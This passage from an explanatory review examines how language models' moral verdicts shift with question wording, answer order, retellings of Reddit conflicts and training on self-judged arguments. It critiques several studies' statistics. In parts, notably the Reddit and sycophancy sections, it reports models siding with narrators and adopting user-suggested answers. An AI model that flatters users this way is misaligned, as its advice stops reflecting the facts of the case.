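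Some of these results are more reliable than others. For Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, only 43 percent of the sets of four yes-or-no questions had a usable answer to every question, and its result with letters covers 11 dilemmas. Huang reports 276 components with 95 percent intervals that aren't adjusted for the number of comparisons. If there were no biases, about 14 of these intervals would exclude zero by chance, but 139 do, so the biases are plainly real as a group. After a correction, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one clear bias. However, the intervals are somewhat too narrow. In a simulation based on the study's own data, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 90 percent of the time on average. A component of 0.05 is therefore weak evidence of a bias if its interval barely excludes zero, but the narrow intervals hardly matter for a component of −0.70.

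### How the reversal is worded

Luna's result depends heavily on the choice to reverse the question by changing one word, "approve" to "oppose". Cheung and colleagues instead rewrote the whole question so that it asked about the opposite action, as in "Should Rosa mention the late payments?" and "Should Rosa leave them out?" Huang repeated the tests in this style on three models, taking some of the opposite questions from the earlier study and writing the rest.

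| Model, without reasoning | Measure | One verb changed | Whole question rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apparent bias | −0.91 | −0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Apparent bias | −0.74 | −0.94 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Word component | −0.03 | −0.29 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Verdict attachment, letters | +0.42 | +0.13 |

Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13 with all three kinds of label, and none of these values was clearly different from zero. Luna also showed a pull toward "no" that had not appeared with the one-word change. The drop is far too large to be drift between the two rounds of testing, since Luna's average stance on identical prompts changed by only about 0.001. The +0.42 therefore reflects Luna's answers to "approve" and "oppose" rather than a general inclination to say yes.

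The Claude models' bias toward "no" looks more robust, because it appeared with both kinds of reversal. But it also varies with the task, and in the test by Lee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 answered no in both frames for only 18 percent of the scenarios. The questions in that test are worded "Will you?" instead of "Do you approve?" and include the consequences of each answer. Either difference could explain the contrast. Because the bias varies this way, a tester can't measure it in one study and subtract it from the results of another.

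### Susceptibility and decisiveness

The average bias also depends on the choice of dilemmas. If every scenario asked whether to torture someone for fun, a model would say that it opposed the act and did not approve of it, however strong its attraction to "no". Its bias would be zero, since there would be no close verdicts for the attraction to tip. Huang tries to separate the model's tendency from the difficulty of the questions with this formula:

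p± = σ((θ ± m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It is the same calculation that turns token scores into probabilities when there are only two possible tokens.

The stance θ comes from a separate test that doesn't ask for a yes or no. The model rates how acceptable the act is on a scale from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. It also rates the opposite act, with three wordings and with the scale running in both directions. The result runs from −1, for complete rejection, to 1. These ratings were fairly steady across the different forms, with a typical spread of 0.10 to 0.21. In the median configuration, only about a tenth of the remaining variation came from chance differences between identical prompts, so more repeats would have done little to reduce it.

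The model's *susceptibility*, m, measures how far the wording shifts the answer, in the same units as the stance. A negative m is a shift toward "no". The number s measures how sharply verdicts change as the stance changes. Huang calls it *decisiveness*, although a smaller s means a more decisive model. When s is near zero, the verdict jumps from almost certain rejection to almost certain approval as the stance crosses the tipping point.

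Two imaginary models have the same susceptibility, m = −0.3, but differ in decisiveness:

| Stance on the dilemma | Bias of a hesitant model, s = 0.3 | Bias of a decisive model, s = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.46 | −0.91 |
| 0.6 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

The decisive model's answer depends almost entirely on the wording when it has no preference on a dilemma, but the wording appears to have no effect when it has a strong preference. A tester who happened to choose only dilemmas on which the model has a strong preference would miss this effect.

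Three configurations with an average bias near zero were quite different cases. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had a word susceptibility of −0.03, and 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, so any strong attraction to a word should have shown up. A modest effect is still possible, since the interval runs from −0.12 to +0.09. Huang calls this configuration "genuinely robust", but that can only refer to the words, because it had a verdict attachment of +0.22 with letters.

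Gemini 3 Flash rated the rule-breaking act as acceptable in several dilemmas where the other models rejected it, and its explanations and free answers agreed with its ratings. Its moral views were therefore unusual but stable. The formula suggests that it had a pull toward the word "no" and an opposite pull toward the first answer, both mostly hidden by its firm views. Because it had only three close calls, these results point to possible biases but don't measure them reliably. Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive (s = 0.03) that the data hardly constrain its susceptibility.

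The value of s depends on more than temperature. Huang ran every configuration at temperature 1, yet s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. In two smaller models whose probabilities Huang could read directly, reasoning halved s while the sampling stayed the same.

If m and s are properties of the model, they should predict its bias on new dilemmas. Huang tested this on Haiku 4.5 with ten new scenarios, fixing the predictions before looking at the yes-or-no answers. The average word component was predicted to be −0.44 and was observed to be −0.49, while the average position component was predicted to be −0.37 and was observed to be −0.32. The averages were close, but the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. Reusing the old average would have predicted the position component better than the formula did. The formula explains well why a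 low average can mislead, but it isn't yet reliable enough to forecast a model's answers.

### Reasoning helps unevenly

Letting models reason before answering reduced the largest biases. The apparent bias moved toward zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5 (from −0.91 to roughly −0.2), 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5.

Other models improved in only one respect or not at all. Maximum reasoning cut Sonnet 4.6's position component from −0.13 to −0.02 but had no clear effect on its pull toward the word "no". GPT-5.4 mini had an apparent bias of +0.01 without reasoning, +0.19 with a little and +0.11 with a lot. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22 as reasoning increased, but its apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09, so a tester who measured only apparent bias would have concluded that reasoning made no difference.

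The reasoning setting is also a poor guide to how much a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5 percent of its answers, and Sonnet 5 produced none in 99.1 percent. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven. Comparing "reasoning on" with "reasoning off" in these configurations would therefore mostly mean comparing answers produced with little or no reasoning in either case.

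What the prompt tells the model to think about matters too. Lee and colleagues tried four instructions on their eight main models and averaged the results:

| Instruction | No in both frames | Yes in both frames | Consistent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Give a tentative answer, argue against it, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
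| Give a tentative answer, imagine the opposite default, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Thinking step by step halved the double noes, but double yeses rose by about half as much as double noes fell. The two instructions that had the model begin with a tentative answer made the models less consistent than no instruction. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits early to inaction then uses its reasoning to defend that choice. But the instructions also differ in other ways, so a test that changed only where the first answer appears would be better evidence. Still, writing more before the final verdict clearly doesn't guarantee a more consistent one, and asking a model to imagine the opposite case can't replace presenting that case in a separate conversation.

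### Answers without yes or no

Because the biases are tied to the answer words and labels, Huang also tried doing without them. One prompt instructed the model to decide, to state "the single course of action" it would take, and not to reply with yes, no or a letter. Two other language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then read each answer and recorded the action chosen, if any.

This moves the problem from the model under test to the judges, where it is easier to check. The two judges agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers that both scored. In the 22,471 cases where both found a clear choice, they never assigned opposite actions to the same answer. All 159 disagreements were about whether an answer made a choice. Swapping the order of the options given to a judge changed none of 2,257 verdicts, so the judges added no position bias of their own.

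Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5 percent of 23,035 answers from 21 of the 23 configurations. But the prompt required a decision, and people who ask a chatbot for advice seldom require one, so ordinary questions should produce more hedging. Hedged answers are also the hardest to code. Huang, the paper's only author, checked 120 difficult cases without seeing the judges' verdicts. Huang agreed with one judge 88 percent of the time, and with the other 78 percent, on whether the answer committed to an action. When Huang and a judge both found a commitment, they almost always agreed on the action.

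For the median configuration, the free answers also had a correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas with both the acceptability ratings and the stance from the balanced yes-or-no questions. Three methods with different weaknesses therefore rank the dilemmas in much the same order, which is better evidence of a real moral preference than any number of repeats of one question. A balanced set of yes-or-no questions can recover that order even from a model that strongly tends to answer "no", as long as some of its answers still depend on the dilemma.

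Free text removes only the biases that come from the answer format. A model with a real omission bias can produce "I would not intervene" as easily as "no", and two accurate judges will both record the answer as inaction. To detect that bias, the tester still has to change what happens by default in the scenario and ask again.

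## Everyday conflicts from Reddit retold in different ways

The tests so far mostly use short dilemmas that end with a fixed question. People who want moral advice usually tell a longer story about something they did, including excuses and second thoughts. On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people post such stories about their conflicts and ask who was in the wrong, and other users reply with a verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 of these posts from January to March 2025 to test how much a model's verdict depends on the way someone tells the story.

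The models tested were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, all now out of date. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or answer that the post left out necessary information.

### Eleven versions of each post

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven altered versions of every post. The researchers kept Gemini out of the test because models may favour text they wrote. Each of the four models judged each original post three times, and its most common verdict became the reference. It then judged each altered version once, and any verdict that differed from the reference counted as a flip. This produced 129,156 judgments of altered posts.

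| Type of change | What Gemini did | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surface | Removed a minor sentence | 7.9% |
| Surface | Changed a trivial detail, such as the weather | 6.9% |
| Surface | Added an irrelevant sentence | 8.1% |
| Point of view | Kept the first person but removed all traces of Reddit | 21.3% |
| Point of view | Retold the story in the third person | 27.3% |
| Persuasion, against the narrator | Added an expression of guilt | 10.5% |
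| Persuasion, against the narrator | Added that other people blame the narrator | 11.6% |
| Persuasion, against the narrator | Added that the narrator has done this before | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, for the narrator | Added a claim of innocence | 11.0% |
| Persuasion, for the narrator | Added that other people support the narrator | 9.1% |
| Persuasion, for the narrator | Added that the other party has done this before | 10.6% |

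The average flip rate was 7.5 percent for surface edits, 10.8 percent for persuasion and 24.3 percent for point of view.

Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts. Both thought that all 100 kept the central conflict, and both gave 94 an overall pass. One reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8. They agreed on this question for 75 percent of the posts, which means that at least one reviewer noticed a change in 26 posts, but both did in only one. Since their findings overlapped so little, both reviewers probably missed some changes.

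### Reading a flip rate against the noise floor

A flip rate means little without a noise floor, as in the invented example of Rosa and the landlord. If a model blames the narrator of a post 80 percent of the time, two of its answers to the same post will differ 32 percent of the time.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, work out the exact relation for a verdict with two possible values. They studied models that make clinical decisions, where the same patient record led to different actions in 8.7 percent of pairs of runs. If the model blames the narrator with probability p before the change and q after it, then

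expected flip rate = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first two terms add up to the noise floor, averaged over the two texts, and the last term is what the change adds to the flip rate. If the change lowers the model's chance of assigning blame from 80 to 70 percent, the floor is 37 percent and the expected flip rate is 38 percent, only one point higher. A flip rate close to the floor therefore doesn't prove that the change had no effect, and a tester should also count how many verdicts moved in each direction.

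Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took as their noise floor the share of posts on which a model's three verdicts were not all the same. This was between 3.9 and 13.4 percent, and they concluded that surface edits had little effect beyond chance. But this floor is too high for the comparison, because three answers have more opportunities to disagree than one new answer has to differ from the reference. If a model gives its usual verdict 90 percent of the time and one other verdict 10 percent of the time, three runs fail to agree 27 percent of the time, but a fourth run differs from the majority only 12 percent of the time. With two verdicts in play, the second figure is always between one-third and two-thirds of the first. That gives an estimate of how many flips chance alone would produce:

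| Model | Three runs not unanimous | Flips expected from chance | Surface | Persuasion | Point of view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |

Surface edits therefore had a small but real effect on at least three of the models. The surface flip rates for GPT-4.1 and Claude are above even the published floor, while DeepSeek's surface flips could all be due to chance. The corrected floor also matters for persuasion, because DeepSeek's flip rate of 10.6 percent is below its published floor but above the corrected one.

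Repeating the same prompt is only one possible baseline. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two terms from psychological testing: test-retest reliability, which compares answers to the same prompt, and parallel-forms reliability, which compares answers to versions that differ in irrelevant details. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show why a tester may need both. When they changed the patient's gender in medical exam questions, 14.9 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers flipped. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender flipped 14.1 percent, so the first figure is weak evidence of gender bias.

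Surface edits can serve as this second baseline, and changing the point of view flipped about three times as many verdicts. However, the surface edits left at least 90 percent of the text unchanged, while changing the narrator alters almost every sentence. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by matching their paraphrases to the length of the edit. A complete rewording in the original voice would have been a fairer baseline for the point-of-view versions, and it might have flipped more than 7.5 percent of verdicts. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026), each model tested gave the same top answer to all three wordings in only 50 to 75 percent of dilemmas. Those answers were on a seven-point scale, though, so many of the changes may have been small.

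### What a third-person retelling changes

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat the narrator's perspective as morally important. But the versions with a changed point of view also had different prompts. The prompt for the original posts mentioned the forum, asked whether the poster was "the asshole" and used the forum's verdict labels. The prompts for the altered versions presented an ethical dilemma and used labels about who was at fault or in the wrong. The third-person prompt still asked whether the main person was "the asshole", but the first-person prompt did not use the word. Although the original prompt explained its labels in terms of fault, the word may have mattered, since someone who breaks a friend's vase by accident may be at fault without being an asshole. The new wording could help explain why the altered versions drew fewer verdicts against a single party and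 more that blamed everyone or no one.

The first-person version was still a story told by "I", yet it flipped 21.3 percent of verdicts, compared with 27.3 percent for the third-person version. Most of the point-of-view effect may therefore come from removing the Reddit framing and changing the prompt, and only about six percentage points from the change of narrator. This estimate is rough because flip rates don't simply add up, and the first-person and third-person prompts also differed from each other. A cleaner test would use the same question and labels for every version.

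The retelling can also lose facts. Gemini had to use neutral language, call the poster "the main person" and identify everyone else by role. In one published example, the poster's ex-boyfriend, who had given them a gaming chair, became "their partner". Who should keep the chair may well depend on whether the couple are still together. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a retelling can subtly change how responsible or deliberate someone seems.

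A retelling may change the evidence even if it keeps every event. A reader who sees "I barely raised my voice" has only the narrator's word for it, and may suspect the narrator was louder than that. The third-person version, "The main person barely raised their voice", sounds like an established fact. A sensible judge could reach different verdicts on the two versions while holding the same view of shouting.

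The researchers also found that the models explained their verdicts more confidently when the conflict was retold in the third person, and they warn that the way a conflict is presented affects how authoritatively a model gives advice. But the change was tiny. They measured confidence by subtracting the number of words such as "perhaps" from the number of words such as "clearly", and the difference rose by 0.082 per 100 words. That is about one extra word in 1,200, and each explanation was only a paragraph long.

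Newer models show little overall shift when the narrator changes. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) retold posts from the same forum as stories about "Person A" and compared the models' advice on the two versions. A score of 0.5 means that the original post was as likely to get the milder judgment as the harsher one. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. This rules out a large net shift, but a model that often changed its verdict, equally in both directions, would also score 0.5.

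### When "everyone says I was wrong"

One post shows how much a single sentence can matter. The narrator's girlfriend often becomes severely anxious after drinking caffeine. One day, while the narrator is making tea, she asks for an Earl Grey. The narrator asks if she is sure and tries to change her mind. She feels judged, and fears that if the tea does make her anxious, she won't be able to talk to the narrator about it. The narrator admits she is an adult who can decide for herself, and asks whether it was wrong to question her choice. Three of the four models found no one at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend.

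In one altered version, the narrator claims to have done nothing wrong instead of asking that question. Three models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator, whom Claude now called "paternalistic". Verdicts on this post changed unusually often, in 26 of 44 judgments of its altered versions.

The narrator treats the girlfriend the same way in both versions, so a verdict on that act should not have changed. But "asshole" describes a person, and a narrator who insists on being right may deserve the label more than one who is unsure. The models' verdicts could have reflected the narrator's attitude as well as the act.

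Across all the posts, the three changes meant to help the narrator hurt more often than they helped, producing 1,404 flips that newly blamed the narrator and 938 that cleared the narrator. When the researchers repeated a sample of unaltered posts, 15 flips went against the narrator and 20 went in favour, so chance is unlikely to explain the imbalance. Gemini's deletions may be part of the reason. It was instructed to remove anything that contradicted the new sentence, and in one post it deleted the narrator's admission of feeling bad about an outburst, which left the models with less evidence of remorse.

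Changing a verdict in response to new information can be reasonable. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator's past conduct. "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" is only second-hand opinion, but it is still useful evidence because those people probably heard the narrator's side of the story and the narrator had a reason not to mention their criticism. Support from friends is weaker evidence for the same reasons. A careful reader would therefore give more weight to criticism than to support, and the models apparently did too. Criticism changed 11.6 percent of verdicts, compared with 9.1 percent for support, and raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

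Whether 4.3 points is too much depends on how much the sentence should count, and the study has no standard for that. Researchers could show the altered posts to people and see how far their verdicts move, or they could vary the strength of the evidence. When Wang and Koch had other AI agents argue about moral dilemmas, the more capable models tended to resist a majority but give way to a unanimous group. "Everyone" might therefore shift verdicts more than "most people".

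*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that a change of mind should be judged by how good the evidence was at the time, even if the new answer turns out to be wrong. In its experiments, which used factual questions, Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When the suggestion came from a source the prompt described as reliable, the rates rose to 27 and 98 percent. A test that counted every change as a failure would rate Opus 5 far above Sonnet 5, although Opus 5 also ignored most of the well-supported suggestions.

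### The same post with different instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they prompted the models. They normally asked for a verdict and then an explanation. In one alternative they asked for the explanation first, in another they moved the instructions to the system prompt, and in the third they gave the model the post without any instructions. They then used another model to sort the free-form answers from this third version into the five verdicts.

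To save money, the researchers ran this part on 1,200 texts: 100 original posts and 100 of each altered version. Four models and three alternative protocols gave 14,400 answers. The flip rates for the 100 original posts were:

| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in the system prompt | No instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
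| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96.1 percent of all posts, more often than any other model, but 39 percent of its verdicts changed when the researchers moved the instructions. A tester who had only repeated the standard prompt would have thought GPT-4.1 very consistent. The paper describes the moved instructions as identical, but its appendix shows that the researchers also shortened them and reworded the definitions of the verdicts, so some of the 39 percent may come from the new wording.

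Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than anything they changed in the posts. But the two sets of flip rates are not directly comparable, because the 1,200 texts included equal numbers for each of GPT-4.1's four original verdicts. In half of them, GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one, and those verdicts are the least stable. In the full set, 55.6 percent of verdicts blamed the other party, which is the most stable verdict. Its flip rate across all the protocols was 40.5 percent, compared with about 80 percent for the other three. The simple average of the four rates is 71 percent, but with the full set's mix of verdicts it would be about 58 percent. The sample therefore exaggerates the protocol's effect but does not account for all of it.

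The noise floor must also be higher for these posts than for the full set, but the paper doesn't report it. It would have to be many times higher to account for GPT-4.1's 39 percent. Claude's 11 and 13 percent are less certain, especially since a sample of 100 posts gives a margin of error of 6 or 7 points.

The abstract makes the protocols look even less reliable, reporting that verdicts matched across "all three protocols" in only 35.7 percent of cases. That figure makes sense only if one of the three is the free-form prompt, because each model gave the same verdict on 59 to 68 percent of the texts across the three protocols with instructions.

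### How much of the free-form gap comes from coding

Free-text answers avoid a pull toward particular answer words, but they then have to be sorted into the five verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample agreed on about two-thirds of the answers. Their kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57 in the main text and 0.588 in the appendix. The paper is also inconsistent about which model sorted the rest. Two tables name Gemini, but the methods section and the appendix name GPT-4.1-mini, which is also the model the accuracy figures are for.

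GPT-4.1-mini agreed with one person on 47.5 percent of the answers and with the other on 55.9 percent. Errors on that scale could produce a flip rate of about 50 percent even if every model's verdicts had stayed the same. The real error rate is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous answers in this check. The check covered only 59 answers after they removed duplicates. Still, the 55 percent figure may not be accurate.

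GPT-4.1-mini overused the "no verdict" label, giving it to 40 percent of the sample, while the two people gave it to 15 and 19 percent. It also gave this label to 21 percent of the free-form answers to the original posts, and nearly all of these count as flips. If it overused the label to the same degree there, a person would have found a verdict in answers making up about 12 of those 21 percentage points. Some of those answers would have counted as flips anyway.

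Coding was more reliable when the two people decided only whether an answer blamed the narrator. Their kappa rose to 0.76, and GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with them was between 0.79 and 0.90. By this measure, 875 of the 4,800 free-form answers, or about 18 percent, reversed the model's judgment of whether the narrator was to blame. Of these, 775 cleared a narrator whom the same model had blamed under the standard prompt. So much of the 55 percent comes from uncertain coding or from moves between similar verdicts, but the models did blame narrators less often when nobody asked them for a verdict.

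Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, found the same tendency with better coding. They gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 200 posts from the forum, once with a request for comments on the narrator's actions and once with only the post. With only the post, the models dropped between 27.7 and 46.3 percent of the judgments they had made against narrators when asked for comments. Changes in the other direction were much rarer. A difference in format can't explain this gap, because both prompts produced free text and the same classifier coded all of it.

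### Which verdicts flip

Flips were concentrated in certain posts. In 59 percent of posts, none of the three surface edits changed any of the four models' verdicts. If each of those 12 verdicts had the same 7.5 percent chance of flipping in every post, only about 39 percent of posts would have had no flips (0.925^12).

Verdicts that blamed no one were the least stable, but the paper gives two flip rates for them, 30.2 and 54.0 percent. The lower one fits the other results better. The higher one belongs to a set of rates that also includes 50.6 percent for blaming everyone, 29.8 for blaming the narrator and 8.9 for blaming the other party. Since 55.6 percent of verdicts blamed the other party, these rates would put the overall flip rate at 18 percent or more. The reported rate is 12.4 percent, so the rates in this set can't all be right, though the order of the four verdicts is plausible.

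Of the flips caused by changes to the posts, 58 percent reversed whether the narrator was to blame. The others were smaller shifts, such as from blaming the narrator to blaming everyone. Reversals made up 28 percent of GPT-4.1's flips and 78 percent of Qwen's.

To find out whether uncertainty predicts flips, the researchers drew 15 answers to each of 200 posts and calculated the entropy of the verdicts. They divided it by its maximum for five verdicts to scale it from 0 to 1. Posts with higher entropy had more flips. The abstract gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71, but in the results section they range from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The second range is more trustworthy because it comes from an analysis that kept the reference verdict separate from the answers used to calculate entropy. Even at a correlation of 0.49, entropy explains only about a quarter of the variation in flips.

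Part of this correlation is unavoidable. An entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 10 to 5, and two random answers from such a split differ 44 percent of the time. The researchers' model predicts a flip rate of 35 to 55 percent for these posts, which chance alone could produce. At an entropy of 0.05, chance would flip only about 3 percent of verdicts, but the predicted rate is 15 to 25 percent. So the clearest evidence that the way a story is told affects the verdict comes from posts on which the models seemed nearly certain. Testers can use high entropy as a sign that single answers will be unreliable, but a verdict may change in a retelling even when entropy is low.

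### Reasoning models

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models on the 1,200 texts, using the three protocols with instructions. Two of them can be compared directly with a version that doesn't reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three protocols for 67.8 percent of the texts without extended reasoning and 69.2 percent with it. DeepSeek's figure rose from 58.6 percent for V3 to 61.3 percent for R1, its reasoning counterpart. Both gains are within the margin of error of about 4 points. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 78.4 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 58.9 percent, but these models differ in more than reasoning.

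The researchers then searched the written reasoning for signs that a model had checked its conclusion or considered another view. Such checks appeared in 45.8 percent of the reasoning texts according to the main text, but 85.6 percent according to the appendix. When a model checked itself under all three protocols, its verdicts agreed 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent when it never did. Difficult posts probably cause both the checking and the disagreement, since different models tended to check themselves on the same posts.

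## When consistent answers are still misleading

A model can learn to give more consistent verdicts without giving better ones. Three Google DeepMind researchers report such a case in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, an October 2026 study. They had hoped that rewarding a model for good moral arguments would also improve its verdicts.

### A model that judged its own arguments

The researchers trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger Gemma model found 185 candidate dilemmas and restated the two competing duties in each as logical formulas. In the example that guided its search, a man with no money must either steal bread for a starving child or obey the law. The researchers then used a logic solver to keep only the 156 dilemmas in which a person could fulfil either duty but not both, so that the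 smaller model couldn't resolve them with an easy compromise.

The training repeated four steps:

1. The model received a dilemma and one of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, and wrote eight answers that argued from that theory.
2. The same model compared every pair of answers in both orders and picked the better argument. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so this took 56 comparisons. If the pick changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
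3. A formula turned the wins, losses and ties into a score for each answer, with a penalty for length.
4. The researchers adjusted the model so that it became more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

This process gave the model no information about which verdict was right, but the model's preferences among arguments already tended to match people's. The researchers gave the untrained model pairs of arguments that people had rated. When it picked the same argument in both orders, it agreed with people 78.5 percent of the time, and 93.3 percent of the time where people's preference was strongest.

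After training, the model wrote "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "even if" less often, so its answers read more like rulings than discussions. The researchers then tried it on three outside tests:

| Material | What the test counts | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 680 hard MoralChoice scenarios | Verdicts that flip when the two actions swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
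| 1,391 everyday requests for advice | Conflicts in which the model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| The same requests | Answers that accept the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| 709 classical fables | Correct choices of the fable's moral from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The requests for advice come from a benchmark called ELEPHANT, which also has a version of each story told from the other side. A model that backs the narrator both times has contradicted itself about who was at fault.

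After training, the model changed its answer half as often when the options were reordered, but it sided with the narrator about as often as before. The narrator measure also tests consistency, because it changes who tells the story instead of the order of the options. So the experiment shows that a gain in one kind of consistency need not carry over to another. The gain didn't carry over to a different task in which only the order changed, either. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, its preference depended on their order for 38.5 percent of the pairs, up from 29.9 percent before training.

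The evidence about framing is weaker because the model scored its own answers. When the larger Gemma model scored them, the acceptance rate was 54.3 percent before training and 58.6 percent after. Acceptance rose under both sets of scores, but the rates differed roughly tenfold between them. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* likens this use of language models to "having the students mark each other's homework".

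The flips may also have halved partly because the model became more decisive. It sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7, so chance probably caused some of the original 14.3 percent, and a more decisive model varies less by chance.

The untrained model also gave steadier verdicts when the researchers put four randomly chosen examples into its prompt. Reordering then flipped only 4.3 percent of its verdicts, fewer than after training. But the model also called 103 of 587 easy scenarios impossible to resolve, compared with 5 without examples.

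The researchers suspect that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts accepts the user's premises because that is the quickest way to reach one, though they didn't test this. They trained only one small model. Two variants of the training, one of which replaced the novels with computer-generated dilemmas, also made the model's answers more consistent under reordering but didn't make it less likely to side with the narrator.

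### Changes that should matter

A model that always answers "no" is consistent, but reversing the question exposes the pattern. A model that always recommends following the rule would pass that test, and would also pass any test that swaps the labels or positions of the answer options. Only changing the facts of the case can show whether they affect its recommendation.

In Rosa's case, it shouldn't matter whether the landlord phones or writes. It should matter if Tom paid late because his bank made a mistake. A good test includes both kinds of change and compares how often each one alters the verdict, as these imaginary models illustrate:

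| Imaginary model | Verdicts that change when they should not | Verdicts that change when they should | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows the rule | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reacts to any edit | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Responds to the facts | 5% | 80% | 75 points |

A tester who measured only the first kind of change would rank the rule-follower above the model that responds to the facts.

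Real models have behaved much like the rule-follower. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 one-sentence scenarios from earlier psychological studies and changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed as well. They recruited Americans online and had each one rate either the originals or the new versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The analysis covers 374 people. Four models rated both versions ten times. The average ratings for four of the scenarios were:

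| Original | New version | People | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbor | On an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | To kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

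Across all 30 scenarios, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points and GPT-4o mini's by 0.42. The model's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.99. Anyone who mistook the new versions for paraphrases would have called the model almost perfectly consistent.

On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher, so checking for agreement with people would not have revealed the problem either. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models respond more to similar wording than to similar meaning. They suspect that the original scenarios, or ones very like them, were common in the training data.

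The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Many of the new sentences are absurd, and a puzzled person may pick a number near the middle of the scale, which would look like a change of moral view. The models might also have read "shave" as a typo for "shame", although the instructions told both the models and the human participants that odd wording was not a mistake.

The models are also old. The two that most resembled people, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, moved by 1.18 and 1.25 points. The 2026 models that Chandak and colleagues tested on medical dilemmas did change their verdicts when a patient's wishes were reversed.

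### Which changes should matter?

Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on MoralChoice scenarios rewritten with changes that are harder to classify than reversing a prisoner's guilt. One kind of change stated the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing greater loss of life. Another described suffering vividly, for instance by mentioning terrified screams. The third replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family or friends. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. Personal ties had the largest effect on people, raising the share who chose to break the rule by 12.2 percentage points, followed by vivid suffering at 10.5 and stated benefits at 8.3. For the average model, stated benefits had the largest effect, followed by vivid suffering and then personal ties.

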